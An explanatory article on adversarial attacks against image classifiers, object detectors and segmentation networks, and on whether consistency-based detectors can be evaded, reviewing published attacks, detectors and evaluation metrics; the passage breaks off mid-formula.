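# Can adversarial attacks evade defences that check whether outputs are consistent?

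## What a consistency check is and what it means to evade one

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input to make the model give a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Some defences try to make the model answer correctly despite the attack. Others leave the model unchanged and add a detector that flags inputs that look manipulated. A consistency check is a detector that looks for contradictions between parts of one output or between several outputs for the same input. Several published checks have failed against attackers who knew about them. How hard a check is to evade depends on what the attacker wants the model to output and how much of the input they can change.

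A consistency check needs a model that produces a structured output, meaning a prediction with several linked parts. For example, a multi-label classifier predicts separately whether each label is present. Given a photograph of a person riding a bicycle, it should predict four labels: person, bicycle, wheeled vehicle and vehicle. Other structured outputs include a class for every pixel, a list of objects with a box around each, and the transcript of a recording.

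A defender can use the links between labels. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) shows an attack that switches off "bicycle" but leaves "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" on, so the output reports a vehicle of no particular kind. With larger changes to the image, the attack also switched off "person", which it had not targeted, because the classifier's labels are strongly correlated.

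### How an attack finds its perturbation

The change to the input is called an adversarial perturbation. Most experiments cap its size, measured by a stated norm, and this cap is the perturbation budget, ε. Under the common L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows every pixel value to change at once, each by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

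The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work on robust training. Each round applies this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the attacked image after t rounds, y the correct output and θ the model's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model is. Its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α sets the size of the step. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the permitted range B_ε(x) back into it. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. Another step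 would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108.

An attacker who wants a particular output replaces y with that output and takes steps that lower the loss instead of raising it. For a structured output, the loss can cover any number of parts, so the target can be to turn "bicycle" off and leave everything else unchanged. An attacker who also wants to pass a detector adds a term for the detector's score to the loss.

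Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from single-label classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, with no detector attached. When an attack on a defended system fails, the search may simply have been poor, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success, which produces an actual input that gets through.

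### Allowed outputs and agreement scores

The simplest consistency check is a fixed set S of allowed outputs. The check passes an output that belongs to S and flags any other. Four labels can be on or off in 16 combinations. Suppose that bicycles are the only vehicles in this small vocabulary. Then "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" have to be on together or off together, while "person" may go either way, and S has four members:

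- no labels at all
- person
- bicycle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle
- person, bicycle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle

The attack that removed only "bicycle" produced "person, wheeled vehicle, vehicle", which is not on the list. Real systems apply the same test, but they have more labels and take their rules from a label hierarchy, which is a graph of parent and child labels.

Alternatively, a check can score how well several predictions about the same input agree and raise an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare two models that look at the same road image: an object detector, which draws boxes, and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object. Two findings match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example by 50% of their combined area. The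 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's findings that have a match and the share of the segmentation model's findings that do. If the detector reports five objects, the segmentation model reports four, and three match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

In one pair of models that Chen and colleagues tested, clean images had an average consistency score of 0.91. A PGD attack on the object detector alone lowered the average to 0.10, while an attack built to fool both models and keep them in agreement scored 0.52. Setting a threshold between the clean and attacked scores involves a trade-off, because a threshold of 0.75 flags some clean images and one of 0.2 misses some attacked ones.

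### Wrong outputs that no rule can flag

A check that receives only the model's output cannot detect a false output that is consistent. If F is the model and D is the check, the verdict on an image x is D(F(x)). Suppose an attacker alters the photograph of the cyclist until the model outputs only "person". That output is false, since the bicycle is still there, but it is a member of S, because many photographs show a person and no vehicle. D's verdict depends only on the output, so D passes "person" whichever image produced it.

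Stricter rules cannot fully prevent evasion. Removing "person" from S would catch this attack, but it would also raise a false alarm on every correctly labelled pedestrian. In the example, S has four members and only one is true of the image, so the check cannot flag the three wrong ones. A smaller S would let fewer wrong outputs through, but to avoid false alarms it must still include every output that unattacked images produce.

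The same argument applies to agreement scores if we treat the two predictions as a single output and let S be the set of all pairs that score above the threshold. A pair of predictions can pass the check when both models make the same mistake. Requiring agreement still helps the defender in practice, because one perturbation must now cause matching errors in both models. The argument does not settle the case of checks that also use the model's internal features, because those checks have more information than the output alone.

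Evasion therefore requires an output that both serves the attacker's goal and lies inside S, and an image within ε of the original that makes the model produce that output. We can check the first condition by reading the rules, but the second depends on the particular model, and only an attack or a proof can establish it.

The street scene provides an example of each kind. An attacker who wants to remove the person has to change only one label, because the remaining labels, "bicycle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle", correctly describe a parked bicycle. Removing the bicycle means changing three labels. An attacker who wants to remove "bicycle" but keep "vehicle" can't evade the check with any budget, because no allowed output has that combination.

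Mahmood and Elhamifar tested whether having to flip the extra labels makes an attack harder. On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, with 35 labels and a budget of 0.004, an attack that flipped one label and held all the others fixed succeeded on 99.1% of images, and the label check flagged 94.9% of those successes. When the attack also flipped the related labels that the hierarchy required, it succeeded on every image and the check flagged none. Any output inside S passes the check automatically, so the finding is that the attack could reach S every time without a larger budget.

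Making an object vanish is usually the easier goal, because most scenes remain plausible with one object fewer. An intersection without a stop sign, for example, looks ordinary. Turning the stop sign into a speed limit sign is riskier for the attacker. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example. A detector that has learned which objects appear together can flag a speed limit sign at an intersection, so the attack must also make the rest of the scene fit.

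Yin and colleagues write that hiding attacks "generally do not cause context violations", yet when they hid objects without regard to the check, only 30% of the successful attacks on Pascal VOC and 11% of those on a second collection, MS COCO, went unflagged. This is probably because the check scores the object detector's internal features, region by region. A perturbation can disturb those features even where the final list of objects looks normal. Hiding is therefore easy against rules that examine only outputs, but a check with more information can make it harder, at least for an attacker who ignores the check. When Yin and colleagues designed the hiding attack to pass the check, 87% of the successful attacks on Pascal VOC and 76% of those on MS COCO went unflagged.

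### What the attacker knows

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or goals.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model and the detector. A white-box attacker knows both completely, including their parameters. A gray-box attacker knows how they are designed but not their parameters or training data. Yin and colleagues let such an attacker train a substitute system and attack that instead, in the hope that the perturbation will also work on the real one. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge of either and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

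Attacks also differ in whether they take the detector into account. A non-adaptive attack aims only to fool the model, while an adaptive attack aims to fool the model and pass the detector at the same time. Many authors use "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the model alone. For example, *RAID* (2020), a paper on another kind of detector, defines a "static" adversary who runs white-box attacks on the network without knowing that a detector exists. A detector that performs very well against "white-box attacks" may therefore never have been tested against an attack designed to evade it.

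Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence must pass tests against non-adaptive attacks, but that these tests are "of very limited utility" and a defender cannot count on keeping the design of a defence secret. They accept small secrets, similar to cryptographic keys, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Consistency rules make poor secrets by this standard, because a defender cannot replace a fact such as "a bicycle is a vehicle" after a leak. That fact is also common knowledge, and Mahmood and Elhamifar built their hierarchy from WordNet, a public dictionary of word relations.

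### Measuring evasion

Three rates describe an attack on a system with a detector. The fooling rate is the share of attempts that change the model's output as intended. The bypass rate is the share of those successful attempts that the detector does not flag. Multiplying the two gives the undetected success rate, the share of all attempts that fool the model and go unflagged.

Quoting only the fooling rate or only the bypass rate can mislead. Yin and colleagues tried to make an object detector on Pascal VOC assign a wrong category. The non-adaptive attack had a fooling rate of 97.0% but a bypass rate of 19.9%, so 19% of attempts succeeded undetected. The adaptive attack had a lower fooling rate, 88.6%, but a bypass rate of 90.5%, so 80% of attempts succeeded undetected. Attacks that made a non-existent object appear had a higher bypass rate, 96.4%, but a fooling rate of only 68.2%, so 66%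 of attempts succeeded undetected.

The detector's false alarm rate is the share of unattacked inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. Papers often report the AUC, the area under the detection curve, because it describes a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

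A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. One detector might catch no attacks until its false alarm rate reaches 5% and catch all of them from there on, while another catches 90% with no false alarms and improves slowly as the threshold loosens. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the first catches no attacks and the second about 90%. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 against an adaptive attack that put nearly all its weight on agreement between the two models. This result favours their check, but an operator cannot work out from it how many attacks the check would stop at a tolerable false alarm rate. Partly for this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, asked authors to report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

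### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

Suppose a system processes one million images, of which 1,000 carry an attack. The detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean images, the false alarm rate Yin and colleagues used to set their threshold.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unattacked images | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |

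Of 100,700 alarms, 800 are true, or fewer than one in a hundred. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% still leaves 9,990 false alarms, about twelve for each true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only about one clean image in 1,250.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful software that watches computer networks for break-ins can be. The same arithmetic applies to a camera. Chen and colleagues' detector handles 20 images a second, so a false alarm rate of 10% would mean two false alarms every second on average. An adaptive attack makes a detector even less useful, because it reduces the 800 true alarms and leaves the 99,900 false ones unchanged.

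### Evading a machine and evading a person

Passing a consistency check is different from going unnoticed by people. The budget ε is a rough measure of how visible a change is, and many attackers don't need their changes to be invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a range of constraints, from changes that nobody could distinguish from the original to inputs with no restriction at all. In one example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a large border, as long as they can watch the fight.

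Other attacks are visible but look innocent. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that resembled graffiti. Their classifier labelled it a Speed Limit 45 sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier received only a cropped picture of the sign, so the experiment did not test whether a check against the surrounding scene would have caught the contradiction.

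The two kinds of evasion can still conflict, because passing a detector may take a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner measured this for a detector that runs a classifier several times with random parts switched off and flags an input if the answers vary. On small colour photographs, evading the detector took a perturbation about five times as large as the one needed to fool the classifier alone, though people still could not see it. On handwritten digits, the average size rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where a person would start to notice.

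## The first detectors and how they were broken, 2013 to 2018

The technique that later broke most detectors predates them. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked programs that sort PDF files into malicious and legitimate. Such a program computes a score g(x) for each file x and blocks the file if the score is zero or higher. An attacker who knows g can lower the score by gradient descent, staying within a maximum distance of the original file, much as PGD does. If the attacker doesn't know g, they can collect similar files, train a substitute model on them and attack that.

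Lowering g alone has a weakness. The search can drift into regions where the program saw almost no training data, and get stuck there without evading it. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term that favours resemblance to legitimate files:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ that the attacker has collected. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how close x must be, and λ weights the whole term. They called this term mimicry and warned that it may require more changes to the file. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, attacks tested on neural networks had little success without mimicry but did very well with mimicry and full knowledge of the network.

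Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described images that a network misclassifies although people cannot tell them from ordinary ones, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tentatively suggested that such images are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to practically every ordinary image. If so, an attacked image should carry some statistical trace.

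*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks and uses this idea to derive a fast attack. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss, whereas PGD takes many small steps. Several early detectors got good results because they were tested against this attack and others of similar strength.

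### Comparing predictions before and after a transformation

Most early detectors examined one image, or a network's response to it, for signs of tampering. Feature squeezing compares two predictions, which makes it a close relative of later consistency checks. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran a classifier on an image and again on simplified copies of it. One kind of copy has fewer shades per pixel. In another, the median of the neighbouring pixels replaces each pixel. The detector then adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

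$$\text{score} = \lVert p(x) - p(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \rVert_1$$

If the classifier gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10% on the original, but 20% and 80% on the copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2. If there are several kinds of copy, the detector uses the highest of their scores.

The method suits MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that stay legible in pure black and white. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a cutoff at 0.5, an attack that shifts a pixel by 0.3 does not change that pixel in the black-and-white copy if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Xu and colleagues tested eleven non-adaptive attacks (ten on MNIST, nine on ImageNet). Their best detectors caught 98% of the successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and 86% on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The false alarm rates were 4%, 5% and 8%, respectively.

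On CIFAR-10 the detector did far worse than those averages against the fast gradient sign method, the crudest of the eleven attacks, catching only 21% of successful attempts. Xu and colleagues suspected that this attack's larger changes survive the squeezing. Squeezing a clean photograph often changes the prediction a good deal, so the threshold was 1.14 on CIFAR-10, against 0.0029 on MNIST. An attacker on CIFAR-10 could therefore escape detection even if the predictions before and after squeezing differed by more than half the maximum.

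### Ten detectors against three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven recent papers against three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker is non-adaptive, the limited-knowledge attacker is adaptive and gray-box, and the perfect-knowledge attacker is adaptive and white-box.

They ran the zero-knowledge test with a stronger attack than most of the original papers had used, and six of the ten schemes did significantly worse than their designers had believed. The sizes in the table are average L2 distances, the Euclidean length of the change. Fooling the undefended MNIST classifier took an average change of 2.05.

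| Detector | Attack that ignores it | Attack aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST: flags 98.5%. CIFAR-10: flags 70%, with 40% false alarms | MNIST: always succeeds, size 2.26 |
| Second network that examines the image | MNIST: flags 98% | MNIST: always succeeds, size 2.31 |
| Second network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10: flags 81%, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: succeeds, size rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
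| Unusual use of minor principal components | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by leaving those components alone |
| Classifier that receives only the major components | Not reported | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | MNIST: flags 62%, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a whole batch of images | Misses batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
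| Density of inner features | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: succeeds, size 3.81 |
| Disagreement when random parts are off | Flags 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time |
| Blurring before classification | MNIST: undoes 80% of weak attacks | Succeeds with no larger change |

Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. The detector that checked the minor components worked on MNIST because the attack left faint marks in the blank margin around each digit, and the minor components consist largely of margin pixels. Photographs have no blank margin, and on CIFAR-10 the difference between attacked and clean images disappeared.

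The density detector uses Biggio and colleagues' mimicry term as a defence. It measures how close an image's inner features are to those of training images with the same label, and flags the image if they are too far away. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as *more* typical than the originals, which counts against the idea that attacked images are improbable, at least by this measure.

### The joint loss

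For the perfect-knowledge tests, Carlini and Wagner started from an attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a target class t:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Z holds the classifier's raw class scores, before their conversion to probabilities. The loss ℓ falls as the target class overtakes its nearest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. The constant c balances success against the size of the change. To evade the density detector as well, they added one term:

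$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\left(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\right), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

KDE is the detector's density estimate, and τ is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The new term is zero once the attacked image's estimated density is at least as high as that of half the training images.

Where the detector was a second network, attackers merged it with the original classifier to form a single classifier with one extra class, "detected". That class gets the score (D(x) + 1) × max Z(x), where max Z(x) is the highest score among the ordinary classes and D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the highest ordinary score is 8, "detected" scores 12 and wins when D(x) = 0.5, but scores 4 and loses when D(x) = −0.5. Any attack that makes the merged classifier choose an ordinary target class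 has also evaded the detector, so the existing attack works unchanged.

A detector with a usable gradient gives the attacker a second loss to lower, alongside the loss for fooling the classifier. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small step lowers both losses, because the attacker can scale the two downhill directions to equal length and add them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values to adjust, so the attacker has many such steps to choose from. This argument covers only single steps and does not prove that the search will end at an undetected adversarial image within the allowed distortion. The attacks on MNIST did need larger changes.

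The form of the extra term strongly affects whether the attack works. The merged classifier failed against the detector that switches off random parts of the network. The detector still caught 60% of attacks, and would have looked fairly robust if Carlini and Wagner had stopped there. Its score came from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of c balanced the terms. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the score from the attack. They sampled several versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and minimised the average loss over all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, because an image that gets the same wrong answer from every version leaves no disagreement to detect.

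Keeping the parameters secret helped little. When attacker and defender each trained on a different half of MNIST, attacks built on the attacker's version of the "extra class" defence fooled the defender's version 98% of the time. The changes to the images had an average size of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence.

### Feature squeezing against an adaptive attack

Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but Warren He and colleagues (2017) soon attacked it in the same way, by adding the squeezing score to the attack loss. They reported 100% success against an early version of the detector, which had a threshold of about 0.31 on MNIST. Xu and colleagues reran the attack with their lower threshold of 0.0029 and a different classifier. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as a success, and on 24% when the target was the least likely class.

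Xu and colleagues argued that even these rates overstated the danger, because the attack could change any pixel by any amount and many of the resulting images looked suspicious. After they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1% or less. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack's search seems to have run without that limit and so did not favour changes that would survive clipping. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the joint detector with little visible distortion.

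The defenders also tried choosing the black-and-white cutoff at random, which cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attack aimed at three cutoffs at once raised it to 47%, but changed the images even more.

### Obfuscated gradients and random defences

Reducing the number of shades creates another difficulty for the attacker. Rounding is a staircase function: it is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often defences owed their apparent strength to obstacles like this. They called the effect obfuscated gradients and described three causes:

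- operations such as rounding, which have no useful gradient
- random choices, which make the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next
- long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes

An attacker can get past rounding by using the real defence to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If a transformation barely alters the image, the approximation can treat the image as unchanged. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

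For random defences the attacker averages. *Expectation over transformation* comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), a paper on attacks that keep working when the viewpoint changes. If the defence applies a random transformation t, drawn from a set T, before the classifier f, the attacker optimises the average outcome and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

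$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

At each step, the attacker draws a few random transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. Ten samples per step were enough to break a defence that randomly switched off neurons. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had called an attack over the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack had to work in ten out of ten trials to count.

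Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, leaving out those with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The robust training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its classifier kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at ε = 0.031.

One of the nine defences was a detector that measured how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours were distributed. Its designers had tested it with an attack that used a joint loss to try to fool the classifier and the detector together, and the attack never succeeded. Their attack could change the image by any amount, so it should always have succeeded, and its complete failure meant that the search was stuck. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made the classifier very confident in its wrong answer.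 This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of clean ones.

### The first attacks on structured outputs

All of this concerned classifiers that give an image one label. In 2017 two groups published general methods for attacking models whose outputs have many parts. Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated such an output as many separate classifications. In segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, each pixel is a target. In object detection, each candidate box is one. Their method, dense adversary generation, picks a wrong label l′ₙ for each target tₙ with true label lₙ and minimises

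$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\right]$$

where f is the raw score of a class at that target in image X. Each step uses only the targets that the model still gets right. The attack therefore stops working on a pixel as soon as its label is wrong, whether or not the pixel has reached the chosen wrong label.

Xie and colleagues' perturbations reduced one segmentation network's average overlap between predicted and true regions from 65.5% to 4.1%, and one object detector's accuracy score from 69.1% to 5.9%. Shuffling a perturbation's rows and columns made it almost harmless, so the damage came from its pattern rather than its size. The researchers also added together the perturbations for two object detectors and two segmentation networks. The sum was still very small, but it reduced all four models' scores to about 5%. A single perturbation can therefore cause errors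 in models for different tasks at once, although this experiment did not require those errors to match.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, addressed a different obstacle. The natural measure of damage to a transcript is the word error rate, and it has no useful gradient because it comes from counting. Houdini multiplies that measure by a smooth quantity:

$$\bar{\ell}_H = \Pr_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[g(x, y) - g(x, \hat{y}) < \gamma\right]\cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

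Here y is the correct output, ŷ the predicted one, g the model's score for a complete output, and ℓ the task's measure of error. Suppose a wrong transcript has a word error rate of 0.4. If the model gives it the same score as the correct one, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.2. If the wrong transcript scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.39. The attack can raise this loss smoothly, and it gives more weight to outputs with larger errors.

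Houdini made a model that locates a person's joints in a photograph misplace every joint within about 100 steps, while an attack on the ordinary training loss failed to do so in 300. In speech recognition, at the smallest perturbation limit, Houdini caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack on the training loss, and listeners could hardly tell the altered recordings from the originals.

### The hope that linked outputs would be harder to falsify

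Neither objective contains a term for agreement between the parts of the output. An attacker who wants a coherent false output has to control many parts at once, and there were signs that this might be difficult. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, repeats an argument that fewer perturbations presumably work against segmentation than against classification. In speech recognition, Cisse and colleagues found that when the target transcript sounded very different from the original, the attack usually produced errors other than the intended ones. One attack meant to produce "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness" instead produced "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser".

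Their results on images were less encouraging for defenders. The false body poses made an "overall plausible impression", with ordinary mistakes such as swapping left and right limbs. Their attack also made a segmentation network output the correct label map of a different street photograph, so the output broke no rule about which labels belong together.

A defender might still catch such an attack by checking more than the final output. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* that nobody had yet studied how to detect attacks on segmentation networks. These networks label each pixel partly from its surroundings, and they hypothesised that an attack would disturb this dependence. A defender could then look for the disturbance by segmenting overlapping patches of the image separately and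 comparing the labels where the patches overlap.

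## Agreement between image patches and video frames, from 2018

Xiao and colleagues' experiments supported their hypothesis. Overlapping patches of an ordinary photograph mostly got matching labels. In patches of an attacked image, the perturbation lost some of its effect and the labels conflicted. Their detector checks for these conflicts.

### The patch check step by step

1. Pick a random square of 512 by 512 pixels, and a second one that lies 32 to 64 pixels further right and 32 to 64 pixels further down.
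2. Run the segmentation network on each square separately.
3. Compare the two sets of labels in the area where the squares overlap.
4. Repeat this for K random pairs, average the K scores, and flag the image if the average falls below a threshold.

The overlap makes up between 77% and 88% of each patch, so the two inputs differ only in strips along their edges. The score for each pair is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that have this label in both patches by the number that have it in at least one, and then it averages over the classes:

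$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{cls}}}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij} + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of overlap pixels with label i in the first patch and j in the second, and n_cls is the number of classes that appear in both. Suppose an overlap has 100 pixels and two classes:

| Label in first patch, second patch | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| road, road | 57 | 30 |
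| road, car | 3 | 30 |
| car, road | 1 | 20 |
| car, car | 39 | 20 |
| Score for road | 57/61 = 0.93 | 30/80 = 0.38 |
| Score for car | 39/43 = 0.91 | 20/70 = 0.29 |
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.33 |

To show where the conflicts lie, Xiao and colleagues also drew maps of each pixel's entropy. For a pixel m, they segmented K random patches that contain it and computed

$$H(m) = -\sum_j V_m[j]\,\log V_m[j]$$

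where V_m[j] is the share of those patches in which m gets label j. If nine patches out of ten give "road" and one gives "pavement", the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If four give "road", three "car" and three "sky", it is 1.09. In clean images, high values appeared along the edges of objects, where labelling is hard anyway. Attacked images had higher entropy overall.

Xiao and colleagues tested the check on Cityscapes and BDD100K, two collections of street scenes, with two kinds of network, DRN and DLA. They used dense adversary generation and Houdini to force the whole label map towards a chosen target, such as a picture of Hello Kitty or a single label everywhere. With one pair of patches, the AUC against Houdini on Cityscapes was between 0.92 and 0.97. With five or more pairs it rose to 1.00, and on BDD100K it was at least 0.98.

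They compared this with a simpler check, which segments the image before and after blurring and compares the two maps. They call it image scaling, although it blurs the image. It did almost as well against non-adaptive attacks, but an adaptive attacker could add the blur to the front of the network as one more layer and attack the combination. For DRN on Cityscapes, this attack with the Hello Kitty target reduced the AUC to 0 at the stronger blur settings, which means that every attacked image looked more consistent than every clean one.

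### Does randomness stop an adaptive attacker?

The patch check held up much better when Xiao and colleagues attacked it adaptively. At each step, their attack picked K new random patches, computed the gradient that would move each patch's output towards the matching part of the false map, and added these gradients to the gradient for the whole image. On Cityscapes, the AUC stayed at or very near 1.00 with five or more pairs of patches. The lowest AUC with 50 pairs was 0.93, for Houdini with the Hello Kitty target on BDD100K.

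Xiao and colleagues suggest that the check is hard to evade because the defender can choose from so many patches. A full Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, which leaves about 660,000 positions for the first patch and nearly a thousand placements of the second relative to it. However, many of these patches are almost identical, because moving a patch by a few pixels hardly changes its content. An attacker also doesn't need to guess which patches the defender will pick if one perturbation works on nearly all of them.

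This attack failed even though it averaged over fresh random draws, as expectation over transformation does. Either no suitable perturbation exists within the budget, or the search did not find one.

The perturbation budget was not especially tight. Xiao and colleagues capped the root-mean-square change at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and wrote that anything larger would be very visible. The search was more limited, running for about 300 steps, roughly three times as many as the non-adaptive attack needed on average. Their version of dense adversary generation also stops optimising for a pixel once it has its target label, which leaves little margin if a change in the pixel's surroundings shifts the scores.

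The score may also have made the attack look weaker than it was, because every class counts equally, however few pixels it has. Suppose two overlapping areas of 10,000 pixels are almost entirely "road", and each has 50 stray "car" pixels, of which only 10 coincide. The two label maps agree on 99.2% of pixels, but the score is (0.99 + 0.11)/2 = 0.55. An attack can therefore control nearly the whole map and still fail because of a few stray pixels. This may be why the single-label target, which looks like the easiest, did worse than Hello Kitty against the blur check on Cityscapes. An attacker could instead lower the detector's score directly, using a smooth approximation of it, and require a margin at every pixel, but Xiao and colleagues did not try this.

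The results suggest that attacks can fail even when their target is realistic. On BDD100K, one target was the label map of a real street without cars, and the AUC against the adaptive attack was still at least 0.99 with five or more pairs. But this target, like the absurd ones, replaced the whole map, so the attack had to overcome the true content of almost every patch.

Xiao and colleagues trained three networks with the same design from different random starting points. Attacks that gave at least 96% of pixels their target label on one network had little effect on the others, although attacks on ordinary classifiers built from the same designs transferred well. A gray-box attacker who lacks access to the network and trains a substitute may therefore struggle to fool the real one, with or without a detector.

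### Erasing cars instead of replacing the whole scene

In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) re-tested the patch check on two other segmentation networks. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00, again for attacks that replaced the whole label map and weren't designed to evade the detector. So the original result holds up on other networks, but this test doesn't show how well the check detects attacks that change only part of the label map.

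Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tried a more modest goal. Their attack makes cars, pedestrians and other moving objects take the label of the nearest background, and it changes only pixels outside those objects. It minimises

$$\sum_{j \in F} J\left(y_j^{t},\, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\right) + \sum_{j \notin F} J\left(y_j^{\text{pred}},\, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\right)$$

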